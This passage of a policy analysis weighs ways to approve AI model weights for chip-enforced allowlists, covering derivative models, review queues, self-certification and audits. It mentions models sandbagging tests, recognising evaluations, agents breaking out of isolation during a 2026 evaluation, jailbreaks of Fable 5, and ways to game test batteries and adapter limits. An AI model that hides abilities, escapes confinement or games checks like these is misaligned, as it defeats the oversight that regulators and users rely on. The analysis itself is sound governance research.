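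The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold. Its *General FAQ* page says that most fine-tuning won't create provider duties and that the guidelines aren't legally binding. The rule determines who has to write documentation and, for the riskiest models, assess the risks. It isn't meant to certify safety, and it would be a very poor rule for deciding whether a derivative inherits approval. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood fine-tuning that used about 1/1,800 of their original training compute, and other models lose their safeguards after far less.

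A compute threshold also gives odd results for some kinds of derivative. Quantising a model involves little or no training, so it would never approach the threshold. Averaging two models also takes almost no compute, but the Commission says a merged model's total should include the compute used to train the weights it combines. If the same principle applies to the one-third test, merging in a second model that took equal compute to train counts as a modification using 100% of the original model's training compute.

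The guidelines also treat modifications differently depending on who makes them. If the original provider later modifies its own model, the Commission counts the result as the same model, though for systemic-risk models the provider must keep assessing the risk. An allowlist can't easily make this distinction. A chip can't determine who made a change or how much compute it took by comparing hashes, so the authority would need trustworthy records of the training.

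A compute limit might still be useful as a second condition. Small amounts of training can remove refusals, but adding a lot of new capability usually takes more. If an authority had tested a parent's worst-case version, it could let a derivative inherit approval only if its additional training didn't exceed the amount used in that test.

### Approving a class of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer may want to retrain its software every few months, and a full application each time would be slow. The FDA therefore accepts a predetermined change control plan. As the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains, the manufacturer can then make changes that the FDA authorised in the original application, without filing a new one.

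The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effect they will have. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, so it is approving a procedure for making changes, including the tests each new version has to pass.

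Under a weight allowlist, a developer could submit a parent model with a plan for adapting it. The plan might cover adapters up to rank 16, trained on customer-service conversations from named clients. It might also require each adapted model to refuse at least 99% as many harmful test requests as the parent. Any adapter that met the conditions would go on the list without a new review. This is a better rule than a limit on size alone because it also restricts the training data and tests behaviour directly.

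This approach would work best for companies that customise their own models. The FDA's plans rely on one manufacturer to control the device, carry out the changes and answer for the results. But the developer of an open-weight model cannot control how other people fine-tune it. A medical device also has a specific purpose, so its manufacturer can say in advance what a good result looks like. That is much harder for a model that people use for everything from poetry to chemistry.

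### How small changes add up

Suppose a derivative inherits approval if it differs from its parent by no more than 1%, measured by the size of the change relative to the original weights. A developer makes a 1% change and gets the result listed. That model is now an approved parent, so the developer can change it by another 1%, and so on. After n changes in the same direction, the total change is n%. Changes in random directions would partly cancel and total only about √n%, but an attacker has no reason to choose random directions.

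Some family trees on Hugging Face already run to nearly 40 generations. Without any step breaking this rule, the last model in such a line could differ from the original by 40% if every step changed the weights in the same direction, or by about 6% if the directions were random. Similarly, 40 successive rank-16 adapter changes can add up to one of rank 640. The one-third compute test has the same gap if it applies to each modification separately. Four modifications at 30% each would total 120% of the original training compute without any of them exceeding the limit.

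Shang and Chen propose linking certificates in a chain, where each certificate proves that a model is close enough to the one before it. If one link fails, every later model loses its certificate. The chain reliably records which model came from which, but as they describe it, it doesn't limit the total distance between the first model and the last.

The answer is to measure every derivative from the last ancestor that had a full evaluation. If W₀ is that ancestor and W_T is the model after T changes, the rule becomes

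size of (W_T − W₀) ≤ limit

however many steps lie between them. The fortieth generation then gets no more room than the first. This costs no more to prove, because one certificate can compare the two end points directly. A derivative that has used up the allowance needs a full evaluation, and if it passes, later models can measure from it instead.

Some honest developers will be unable to keep a parent's approval. Two successive rank-16 adapters can add up to a rank-32 change, so a strict rank limit would end inherited approval for many ordinary lines of development after one generation. The maker of the latest version also needs the original weights to prove how far the model has moved from them, which may be impossible if the original is a closed model. Fewer than 30% of uploaders currently name even an immediate parent, although the chance to inherit approval would give them a good reason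 to start.

Users can also get around the limit without a chain if they can load several adapters at once. Two adapters that are each just within the limit can together change the parent by about twice the limit when a chip adds both. The limit therefore has to apply to the combined change from all the adapters the chip loads.

### Which submissions could inherit approval

In the example caseload, the 250 quantised copies have the strongest claim, and how far the others can go depends mostly on the parent.

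| Kind of submission | Number a day | Could it inherit approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised copies | 250 | Yes, if the authority can reproduce the file and has tested the parent at that precision |
| Adapters and light fine-tunes | 600 | Only if the parent passed worst-case testing, or an approved plan covers the change |
| Merges | 130 | On the same terms as adapters, if all the merged models share an original |
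| Heavy fine-tunes | 19 | No, because they may add abilities that nobody tested in the parent |
| Newly trained models | 1 | No, because they have no parent |

Worst-case testing could allow a wide range of derivatives to inherit approval from weaker models. If a parent remains harmless even after a capable attacker has done their best to make it harmful, the authority has little reason to examine each customer-service adapter built on it. The limits in this section would then be needed mainly to confirm that the adapter came from that parent and didn't involve much more training than the test did.

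If a powerful parent's safety depends on its refusals, each adapter, light fine-tune or merge made from it would need at least the automated battery unless a plan covered it. If all 600 adapters and light fine-tunes and all 130 merges had such a parent and none had a plan, testing them would cost $73,000 a day, only $27,000 less than testing the entire caseload. Someone who knew the battery's questions could also train a model to pass it.

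## Review before approval

Nobody yet runs pre-approval review, the first of the four routes, for AI weights. But in June and July 2026 the US government held back two companies' new models while it examined them. Other regulators have long reviewed medical devices and computer start-up software before people can use them.

### From submission to appeal

The applicant first gives the authority the weights, along with documents that name any parent model, describe the training and explain what the model is for. The authority has to compute the hash itself from the files it tests. Otherwise an applicant could submit a harmless model for testing and get a dangerous one listed.

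Some developers will not submit their models for approval. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* points out that most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, while US government reviews have so far covered only closed American ones. A Chinese developer might see no reason to apply, so the authority would have to accept applications from people who only want to run the model.

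The authority then issues a provisional licence, because the chip won't run an unlisted model and nobody can evaluate a model without running it. The licence could specify the hash, the test machines and an expiry date, and forbid outside network connections. It could also cap the number of tokens the model uses. The automated test battery assumed earlier uses 20 million tokens, so a cap of 200 million would allow for repeats but be of little use to a company with many customers.

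A licence that covers only one hash may be too narrow. If reviewers fine-tune the model to find its worst-case behaviour, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, every training step produces new unlisted weights. The licence would have to cover any weights the reviewers derive from the submitted file, as long as those weights stay on the test machines.

Confinement can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now believes frontier training should have no live internet access. It also uses several layers of isolation and has teams of its strongest models try to escape them.

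OpenAI's models pass through three stages (research, use by employees and public release), with a safety review before each move. This process is similar to the provisional licence and is already in use, although OpenAI reviews its own models. Under an allowlist, use by employees would need full approval, because employees using a model for practical work are no longer just evaluating it.

Automated tests come next, to identify which models need expert review. Suppose 10 of the day's 1,000 submissions are dangerous, and the tests flag 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. They would flag 9 dangerous models and about 50 harmless ones, so most of the models the experts review would be false alarms. One dangerous model would still pass each day, or 365 a year. Stricter tests would miss fewer dangerous models but flag more harmless ones for the experts to review.

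The experts can approve a model for limited use instead of fully approving or rejecting it. When the US Commerce Department partly relaxed its restrictions on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 in June, it allowed a list of specific organisations to access the model, as Reddie (2026) describes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. An allowlist entry could similarly be valid only on named chips. Once the authority has decided, signing the hash takes seconds.

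A refused applicant should be able to appeal, and to do that they need to know the reasons for the refusal. But if the authority reveals which questions the model failed, the applicant can train the model to pass them and resubmit it. A separate appeal panel could see the full record in confidence, while the applicant gets a summary. A court would normally give someone challenging a decision more than a summary, but withholding the details may be unavoidable if the tests are to stay useful.

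### How the queue grows

Suppose 1,000 submissions arrive each day and the authority can decide 200. The backlog grows by 800 a day and reaches 24,000 after 30 days. If the authority takes cases in order, a model that arrives then waits 24,000 / 200 = 120 days. In general, a model submitted on day t waits

(1,000 − 200) × t / 200 = 4t days

so every day of operation adds four days to the wait. After a year, new applicants would wait four years. Raising capacity to 1,000 after the first month would stop the growth but leave the 24,000 cases in place. With capacity for 1,200 a day, clearing them would take another 120 days.

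For an open model, 120 days is close to a refusal, since interest lasts only about six weeks on average.

At $1 for a light fine-tune, someone who wanted to obstruct the system could add a day to everybody's wait by spending $200 on models to submit. A legal deadline after which models were approved automatically would be worse. With a 30-day limit, reviewers would not reach models submitted after the first week or so in time, and eventually about 800 models a day would go on the list unexamined.

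At 8 reviewer-hours a case, 1,000 cases a day take 8,000 hours, so the authority needs about 1,000 reviewers working 8-hour days. If submissions arrive every day and reviewers work five days a week, it has to employ 1,400, before allowing for holidays. At the $200 an hour assumed earlier for specialists, the work would cost $1.6 million a day, or $584 million a year.

The annual funding of the US government's current testing body would pay for about six days of these reviews. The body is part of the Commerce Department and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

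Reviewing only the 20 heavy fine-tunes and new models would take 160 hours of work a day, or 20 reviewers. An authority with capacity for 200 ordinary cases a day would have no backlog and could spend 80 hours on each model instead of eight.

But eight hours is still a short review. The expert-led testing described earlier takes five specialists four weeks, and testing all 20 this way would take more people than a short review of all 1,000.

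| What the authority reviews | Cases a day | Hours per case | Staff on five-day weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every submission, briefly | 1,000 | 8 | 1,400 |
| Heavy fine-tunes and new models, briefly | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Heavy fine-tunes and new models, with expert-led testing | 20 | 800 | 2,800 |
| One in ten of those, with expert-led testing | 2 | 800 | 280 |

Combining the second and last rows would take about 300 staff, which looks feasible for a large country as long as the other 980 submissions don't need a human reviewer.

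### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented recent case is the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026. It shows what happens when a government wants assurance about a model before people may use it, although it wasn't pre-approval review because the models were already on sale.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had together already spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards.

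At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to block both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), foreign access now required a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports.

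The order didn't specify the security concern. Anthropic later said that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exploit demonstration with eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight succeeded. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this.

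What the government evaluated is less clear. In a letter of 30 June quoted by News Anyway, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented", presumably the risk of the models reaching the wrong people. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*, he also wrote on X that his team had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

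Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a House committee a fuller account in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was CAISI's job. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. None of these accounts specifies which tests CAISI ran or what result would have kept the models offline.

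The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June, 14 days after the order. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects harmful requests. The company said the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

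A weight allowlist would have worked badly in this episode. The classifier is a separate system, so Anthropic could add it without changing Fable 5's weights. Approving those weights wouldn't ensure that anyone kept the classifier on. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use identical weights, one entry would approve both the public version and the restricted one. To approve a hosted model with its safeguards, the authority would have to list the surrounding software too, and the chip would have to check both the weights and the software.

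### How long real reviews take

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came closer to an ordinary pre-release review. OpenAI announced in late June that, at the government's request, it would start with a limited preview for trusted partners. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that there were about 20 partners. CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions on the spot, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began.

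The legal basis for this is an executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It asks agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Developers may still feel some pressure to take part. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's pathway.

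Two or three weeks is fast, but in both cases officials were focusing on a famous company with staff available to help. If each of 1,000 daily submissions took 18 days, the authority would have 18,000 reviews in progress at once.

Medical device review shows how long routine approval can take. Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market through a 510(k), an application arguing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA clears roughly 3,000 of these a year, a total the example caseload would exceed in about three days. Under its current agreement with industry, the agency aims to decide 95% of 510(k)s within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant. With that time included, the goal from fiscal year 2025 is an average of 112 days. The FDA's goal for normal operation is therefore nearly as long as the 120-day wait in the backlog example.

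Software signing can be quicker, but mistakes have been a problem. Secure Boot, a feature of a PC's UEFI start-up firmware, blocks any boot loader (the program that starts the operating system) that lacks a trusted signature. Microsoft reviews and signs other companies' boot loaders for most PCs. This is about as close as everyday computing comes to an allowlist enforced below the operating system.

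In July 2024, researchers at the security company ESET reported that a program Microsoft had reviewed and signed would load any unsigned code from a specially prepared file, bypassing the signature check entirely. The program came with several system-recovery products, and an attacker could copy it to other machines. Microsoft withdrew its approval about six months later, on 14 January 2025. For an AI chip, the equivalent would be approved inference software that quietly loads unlisted weights.

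The storage for withdrawn approvals can also run out. After researchers found a flaw called BootHole in 2020, the industry had to block 3 certificates and 150 boot-loader hashes. According to the documentation for shim, a small boot loader that many Linux systems use, this took up 10 of the 32 kilobytes that PCs typically reserve for withdrawals. An AI chip could have more storage, but it might also have to reject thousands of withdrawn models.

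### What tests can miss

A reviewer can judge a model only by the abilities it shows during testing. A low score may mean that the model refused to answer, as gpt-oss did in biology, rather than that it lacked the ability.

A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of them trained to hide abilities under certain conditions. A second team couldn't reliably identify which ones. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct demonstration consistently restored its full performance, which is a good reason for the provisional licence to allow training. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement wouldn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

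The tests themselves can be poor. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 AI benchmarks and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Without a statistical test, it is hard to tell a real difference from luck, especially when a model scores 91% and the threshold is 90%.

A well-made test can become useless once developers have seen it. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that makes benchmarks, told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that models overfit to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on those questions without improving in general. His point is hard to dispute, though Scale has a commercial interest in governments wanting private tests.

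Scale and CAISI built DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, and Scale kept the questions private. Its 600 questions cover knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to synthesise a compound. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at around 67%. The models answered most questions even when they recognised the possible misuse. An approval authority would have to decide how many such answers are too many, and experts could reasonably disagree about the limit.

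Models can also recognise when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one example of each kind, it would rank them correctly 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that models had since become more likely to tell tests from real use.

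A model that recognises a test can cheat on it, though it won't necessarily do so. A provisional licence may make tests easier to recognise, because a machine with no network connection and a stream of questions about nerve agents is very different from ordinary use in a customer's office. Reviewers could make tests more realistic by copying real conversations and connecting the model to imitation websites. They could also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but they would miss any suspicion it leaves out.

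Pre-release testing of Fable 5 seems to have been good at ruling out a broad failure and poor at ruling out small ones. Testers spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, and Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found one since. But the government had acted on a narrow jailbreak within three days of launch. An authority that refused every model with a narrow jailbreak would probably approve almost none, which was Anthropic's main objection to the suspension.

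### Is review worth the delay?

The best reason to review models before approving them is that some harms can't be undone. If a listed model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, removing the model from the list the next day is too late to help the hospital. Review also gives developers a reason to fix problems before submitting their models.

Checking after listing is reasonable for most models, because the authority can correct a mistake by withdrawing the model, and controlled chips will then stop running it. It is good enough for a customer-service adapter that can do nothing worse than give rude answers. This is the usual argument against requiring review before approval, but it is much less convincing for a model that might help with biological weapons, and the UEFI case suggests that withdrawal can take months.

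The most obvious drawback of review is delay. It affects defenders as well as attackers, because a hospital waiting for a better security model stays exposed. Supporters of review can answer that triage removes most of the delay, and they have a good case if it cuts the number of models the authority examines from 1,000 a day to 20. But those 20 may include the models people most want.

Review also favours large firms. OpenAI could send experts to Washington, and Anthropic has promised the government dedicated staff and a significant amount of computing for testing. A university group with one heavy fine-tune can't do either. Lower fees would help; the FDA, for example, charges small businesses a quarter of its standard 510(k) fee. But a discount doesn't shorten the queue or supply someone to answer the reviewers' questions. The authority would need staff to help small applicants, in addition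 to the 300 or so reviewers.

Reviewers would also face pressure to approve models. CAISI's director was hired and fired within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the agency's officials have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that politics will influence CAISI's findings, although others think being closer to the president could bring it more money. A body that relies on computing and expertise from the companies it reviews would have another reason not to reject their models.

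Pressure can also lead to refusals. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon when the government suspended its models, and a company in that position will wonder whether a refusal is really about safety. There is no evidence that the dispute caused the suspension. But Kessler told the committee that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to. A letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), said the order appeared to be a significant new use of export-control powers.

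The standard remedy for both kinds of pressure is to publish the criteria and the reasons for each decision, and to let someone independent hear appeals. The US has so far moved in the other direction. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the measures it uses or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Keeping test questions secret is sensible, but an applicant who doesn't know the pass mark or the reasons for a refusal has little to appeal against.

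## Self-certification with later audits

Under self-certification, the authority lists a model on its maker's word and leaves the checking to later audits, so there is no approval queue. Nobody appears to use it for AI weights, but websites, Mac software and airliners all depend on something like it, and each has had a well-documented failure.

### From declaration to audit

The maker starts by opening an account and proving who they are. The proof could range from an email address to a company registration backed by a cash deposit. The choice of proof matters because the authority can punish a false declaration only if it can find the person who made it.

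For each model, the maker names the parent model, describes the change and runs the required tests, which might be the $100 automated battery. The maker then signs a declaration containing the model's hash, the parent's hash, the test results and a statement that the model meets the rules. The authority's software checks the signature, confirms that the parent is on the list and signs the new model's hash. These checks take seconds, so approval takes roughly as long as the three hours of testing.

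The maker also has to keep the weights and the training records, because an auditor can't audit a model from its hash alone. A maker who expects to fail could claim to have deleted the weights, so the authority can count missing weights as a failed audit.

Auditors choose models at random, by risk, or both. Random selection means no maker can be sure of avoiding an audit. Risk-based selection concentrates on large models, heavy fine-tunes and new accounts. When a model fails, the authority removes its hash from the allowlist and can suspend the maker's other models. It also has to decide what to do about models derived from the failed one, since other people may have spent weeks building them in good faith.

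### Who checks a model before it goes on the list

If approval rests on a declaration alone, only the maker has tested the model. The EU's AI Act takes this approach for most systems it classes as high-risk. The provider assesses its own system, signs a declaration of conformity and keeps it for ten years. This works if providers are honest and correct, but emergent misalignment means an honest provider can easily be wrong about a fine-tune.

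With automated scanning, the authority runs the test battery itself and lists the model only if it passes. The maker can't invent the results, but can keep submitting new versions until one passes. Suppose the scan misses 10% of dangerous models, and each new version has an independent chance of slipping through. The maker would have a 65% chance of getting a dangerous model listed within 10 attempts and a 90% chance within 22. At $1 per light fine-tune, 22 attempts would cost $22. Real results wouldn't be fully independent, but the authority would still need to limit attempts per account.

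Certification by an accredited private body is closer to outside review than self-certification is. The maker hires a testing firm accredited by the authority, and the firm's approval puts the model on the list. More firms can open as demand grows, while a government office would find it harder to keep up. However, each firm is paid by the companies it judges, and a strict firm may lose customers to a lenient one.

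### The odds of catching a false declaration

Suppose the authority audits a share p of listed models, and an audit of a falsely declared model finds the violation with probability d. The chance of catching one false declaration is then p × d. The chance of missing it is 1 − pd, and the chance of missing all of k false declarations is (1 − pd)^k. So the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − pd)^k

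With p = 2% and d = 0.8, pd is 0.016.

| False declarations by one maker | Chance that auditors catch at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 50 | 55% |
| 100 | 80% |
| 200 | 96% |

The 0.8 is an assumption, and probably a generous one for models that hide their abilities during tests. The formula also assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding the problem. Suppose instead that 80% of violators use a trick that the auditors' tests always expose, and the other 20% use one that the tests never expose. The chance of catching a violator is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.98^k), which is 51% after 50 false declarations and never exceeds 80%. Auditors therefore need to vary their tests as well as their choice of models.

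### Who a fine deters

A false declaration that gains the maker G and risks a fine F is worth G − pdF on average. It stops being worthwhile when

F > G / (pd) = 62.5 × G

The fine would have to exceed $6,250 for a maker who skips the $100 battery, $1.25 million for one who skips $20,000 of agent tests, and $12.5 million for one who skips $200,000 of expert testing.

A large company could pay these fines, but they would bankrupt a start-up. Raising a fine beyond what a maker can pay adds no deterrence. If the authority can collect at most $50,000 from a maker who saves $20,000, pd has to exceed 40%. With d = 0.8, the authority would have to audit more than half of that maker's models.

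Audits work best against a company that expects to stay in business. A firm that sells 50 customised models a year and cheats on all of them has a 55% chance of getting caught each year. If caught, it could lose every listing it has, which may deter it more than the fine. Employees who know about the cheating might also report it.

Someone who needs only one harmful run faces a 1.6% chance of detection, and detection may come too late to prevent the harm. If the run takes one day and an audit takes three, even auditing every model wouldn't prevent it. The authority could still help the police find the culprit if the account is tied to a real name.

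Audits provide almost no deterrent when developers can easily replace their identities. Apple charges developers $99 a year for membership. If an allowlist account cost the same and losing it were the only penalty, the average penalty for a false declaration would be 0.016 × $99, or $1.58. A person who makes 50 false declarations under 50 names has a 55% chance of losing at least one account, but the other models stay listed unless investigators connect the names. A $10,000 deposit would raise the average loss to $160 but shut out most hobbyists.

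### Web certificates and their public logs

*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* bases its approach to approving AI on web certificates, which show that automatic approval can work at large scale. By late 2025, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues certificates for free, was often issuing ten million a day, 10,000 times the example caseload. A website's software requests a certificate and receives a random code, which it places at an agreed address on the site. Let's Encrypt then fetches the code from several points on the internet. If the code matches, Let's Encrypt takes this as evidence that the applicant controls the site and signs the certificate.

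The certificate confirms only that the owner controls the address, not what the owner intends to do with it. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, reported that 83% of phishing sites used encrypted connections in early 2021. Sites need a certificate to encrypt connections, and most of those certificates were presumably correct, because the fraudsters did control their own addresses.

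The public logs offer the more useful lesson for an allowlist. In 2011, a hacker broke into the Dutch certificate company DigiNotar and issued more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one to impersonate Google, mainly to users in Iran, for several weeks before the attack was discovered. Certificate companies now submit new certificates to public logs that anyone can search. The logs use hash trees, like the one Tinfoil builds for model weights, so that others can detect if a log's operator removes an entry. Chrome has required new certificates to be logged since 2018.

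In September 2015, Google noticed in the logs that a Symantec subsidiary had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Further investigation found many more improper certificates. After other failures, the major browsers stopped trusting Symantec's certificates, which drove it out of the certificate business.

A public log of model declarations would help in similar ways. A developer could see who claims its model as a parent, and researchers could see which testing firms approve every model they test. Google could recognise the false certificate at once because it knew which certificates it had requested, but people reading the log would have no comparable way to spot a false declaration about a stranger's fine-tune.

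### Apple's notarisation

Apple's notarisation is very close to a declaration with automated scanning. Developers who distribute Mac software outside Apple's own store sign it with a certificate tied to their account and upload it. Apple's software scans it for malicious content and checks the signatures. If the scan finds no problems, Apple issues a ticket that the Mac checks for when someone first opens the program. According to Apple's developer documentation, notarisation takes under 5 minutes for most software and under 15 for 98% of it, and is not the same as Apple's app review.

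Malware has passed the scan. In August 2020, security researcher Patrick Wardle reported that Apple had notarised programs containing Shlayer, a common kind of Mac adware, after student Peter Dantini found them on a fake website. Apple withdrew the approval on 28 August. Two days later, the same website was distributing new versions, which Apple had also notarised under a different developer account. The second approval is more worrying than the first because it shows how little losing one account hindered the attackers.

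Apple could at least compare the uploads with known malware. An allowlist authority would have a harder job, because a fine-tune with its refusals removed contains no recognisable malicious code.

### Delegated approval in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises Boeing to appoint employees who decide, on the agency's behalf, whether parts of an aircraft design meet the safety rules. At the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans by November 2016.

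Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The House Transportation Committee's final report in September 2020 found that Boeing had evidence of the danger in 2012, when a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. At least four of the employees acting for the FAA knew about this test and didn't report it to the agency.

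The committee also described a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived undue pressure. These employees owed their duty to the FAA, but Boeing paid them and wanted the aircraft finished. Congress later required the FAA to approve the people who do this work and prohibited the company from interfering with them.

The FAA has delegated certification for decades, and US airlines had an excellent safety record for much of that time, so the crashes don't prove that delegation can't work. But the agency had a small number of aircraft designs to watch and about five years to certify the one involved in the crashes. An allowlist authority that delegated testing to AI companies would have far more models to oversee and much less time for each.

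The approvals attest very different things:

| Approval | Who checks | Usual time | What it attests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificate | The certificate company's software | Seconds or minutes | The applicant controlled the web address |
| Apple notarisation | Apple's software | Usually under 5 minutes | A developer account signed this file, and a scan found nothing malicious |
| Delegated aircraft approval | The maker's employees, under FAA oversight | About five years for the 737 MAX | The design meets the safety rules |
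| Bare declaration for a model | The maker | About 3 hours | An account holder promised that these exact weights meet the rules |

Only the aircraft approval involves a detailed examination of whether the product is safe, and it takes by far the longest. Web certificates and notarisation are fast because software can do the checks they require.

### Making the weights public

Andre Kramer, who writes on Substack as andrekramermsc, suggested a different condition in August 2026. Under his scheme, Verified Open Weights, a chip computes a checksum of a model's weights and refuses to run or train the model unless those weights are public. The maker of a derivative could publish only its changes to the parent model. Further training would also require several parties, perhaps three, to agree, so that nobody could easily train a large model in secret.

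Kramer's main worry is concentrated power. He thinks that relying on either company promises or a central licensing body creates a single point of failure, and that openness would allow collective oversight without such a weakness. He doesn't claim that openness would make AI safe.

Publication could let anyone with a suitable chip test a model, so an official audit rate of 2% would no longer limit how many models are checked. Most volunteers would probably choose well-known models, though, and leave obscure ones untested.

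One commenter, who also wrote the LessWrong post on GPU-level enforcement, liked the hardware check but objected that closed models can be safer, because companies can watch for misuse. The commenter cited an espionage campaign in which the attackers split their work into small tasks that each looked innocent. The model didn't detect the plan, but Anthropic discovered the campaign by analysing activity across many sessions.

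Another commenter asked how anyone would enforce the rule on all hardware, why it was better than ordinary legislation, and how Kramer would handle the risk of making powerful weights public. Kramer admitted that it would be a huge undertaking and suggested starting with open models, so that users could be sure they were running the version the developer published. He added that public access need not mean equal access for everyone, and that the scheme could exist alongside other safeguards.

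That reply doesn't fully answer the objection about dangerous weights. Someone who has removed a model's refusals could publish the modified model, pass the chip's check and run it, and everyone else could then download it. Publication also creates a privacy problem. Models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, so a hospital that published a model fine-tuned on discharge letters might expose its patients' private information.

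A public log of hashes, parents and declarations would avoid most of this if the makers gave the weights only to auditors. This arrangement would not allow the independent testing that Kramer wants, but companies would find it much easier to accept.

### California's rules for outside checkers

California has begun to regulate the kind of private body that an accredited version of this route would need. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI laws on 9 September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, as saying that industry can't be expected to "simply grade its own homework". Neither law requires an AI company to hire an auditor, despite the article's headline.

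GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) describes a law that requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether these auditors have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and remain independent of the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing them for reasons including misrepresentation and cybersecurity lapses. Publishing the criteria doesn't mean the state endorses any model.

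Bauer-Kahan's law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. They can't audit their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They can't assign anyone to the audit who had a major role in the audited work while employed by the company in the previous 12 months. Auditors must report any important gaps in their evidence or access and keep their records for at least ten years.

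Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) then moved the deadline for the verifier criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and the deadline for the registry from 1 January 2029 to 1 December 2027. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that the auditor programme in an older version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to administer. The companies would pay for the audits.

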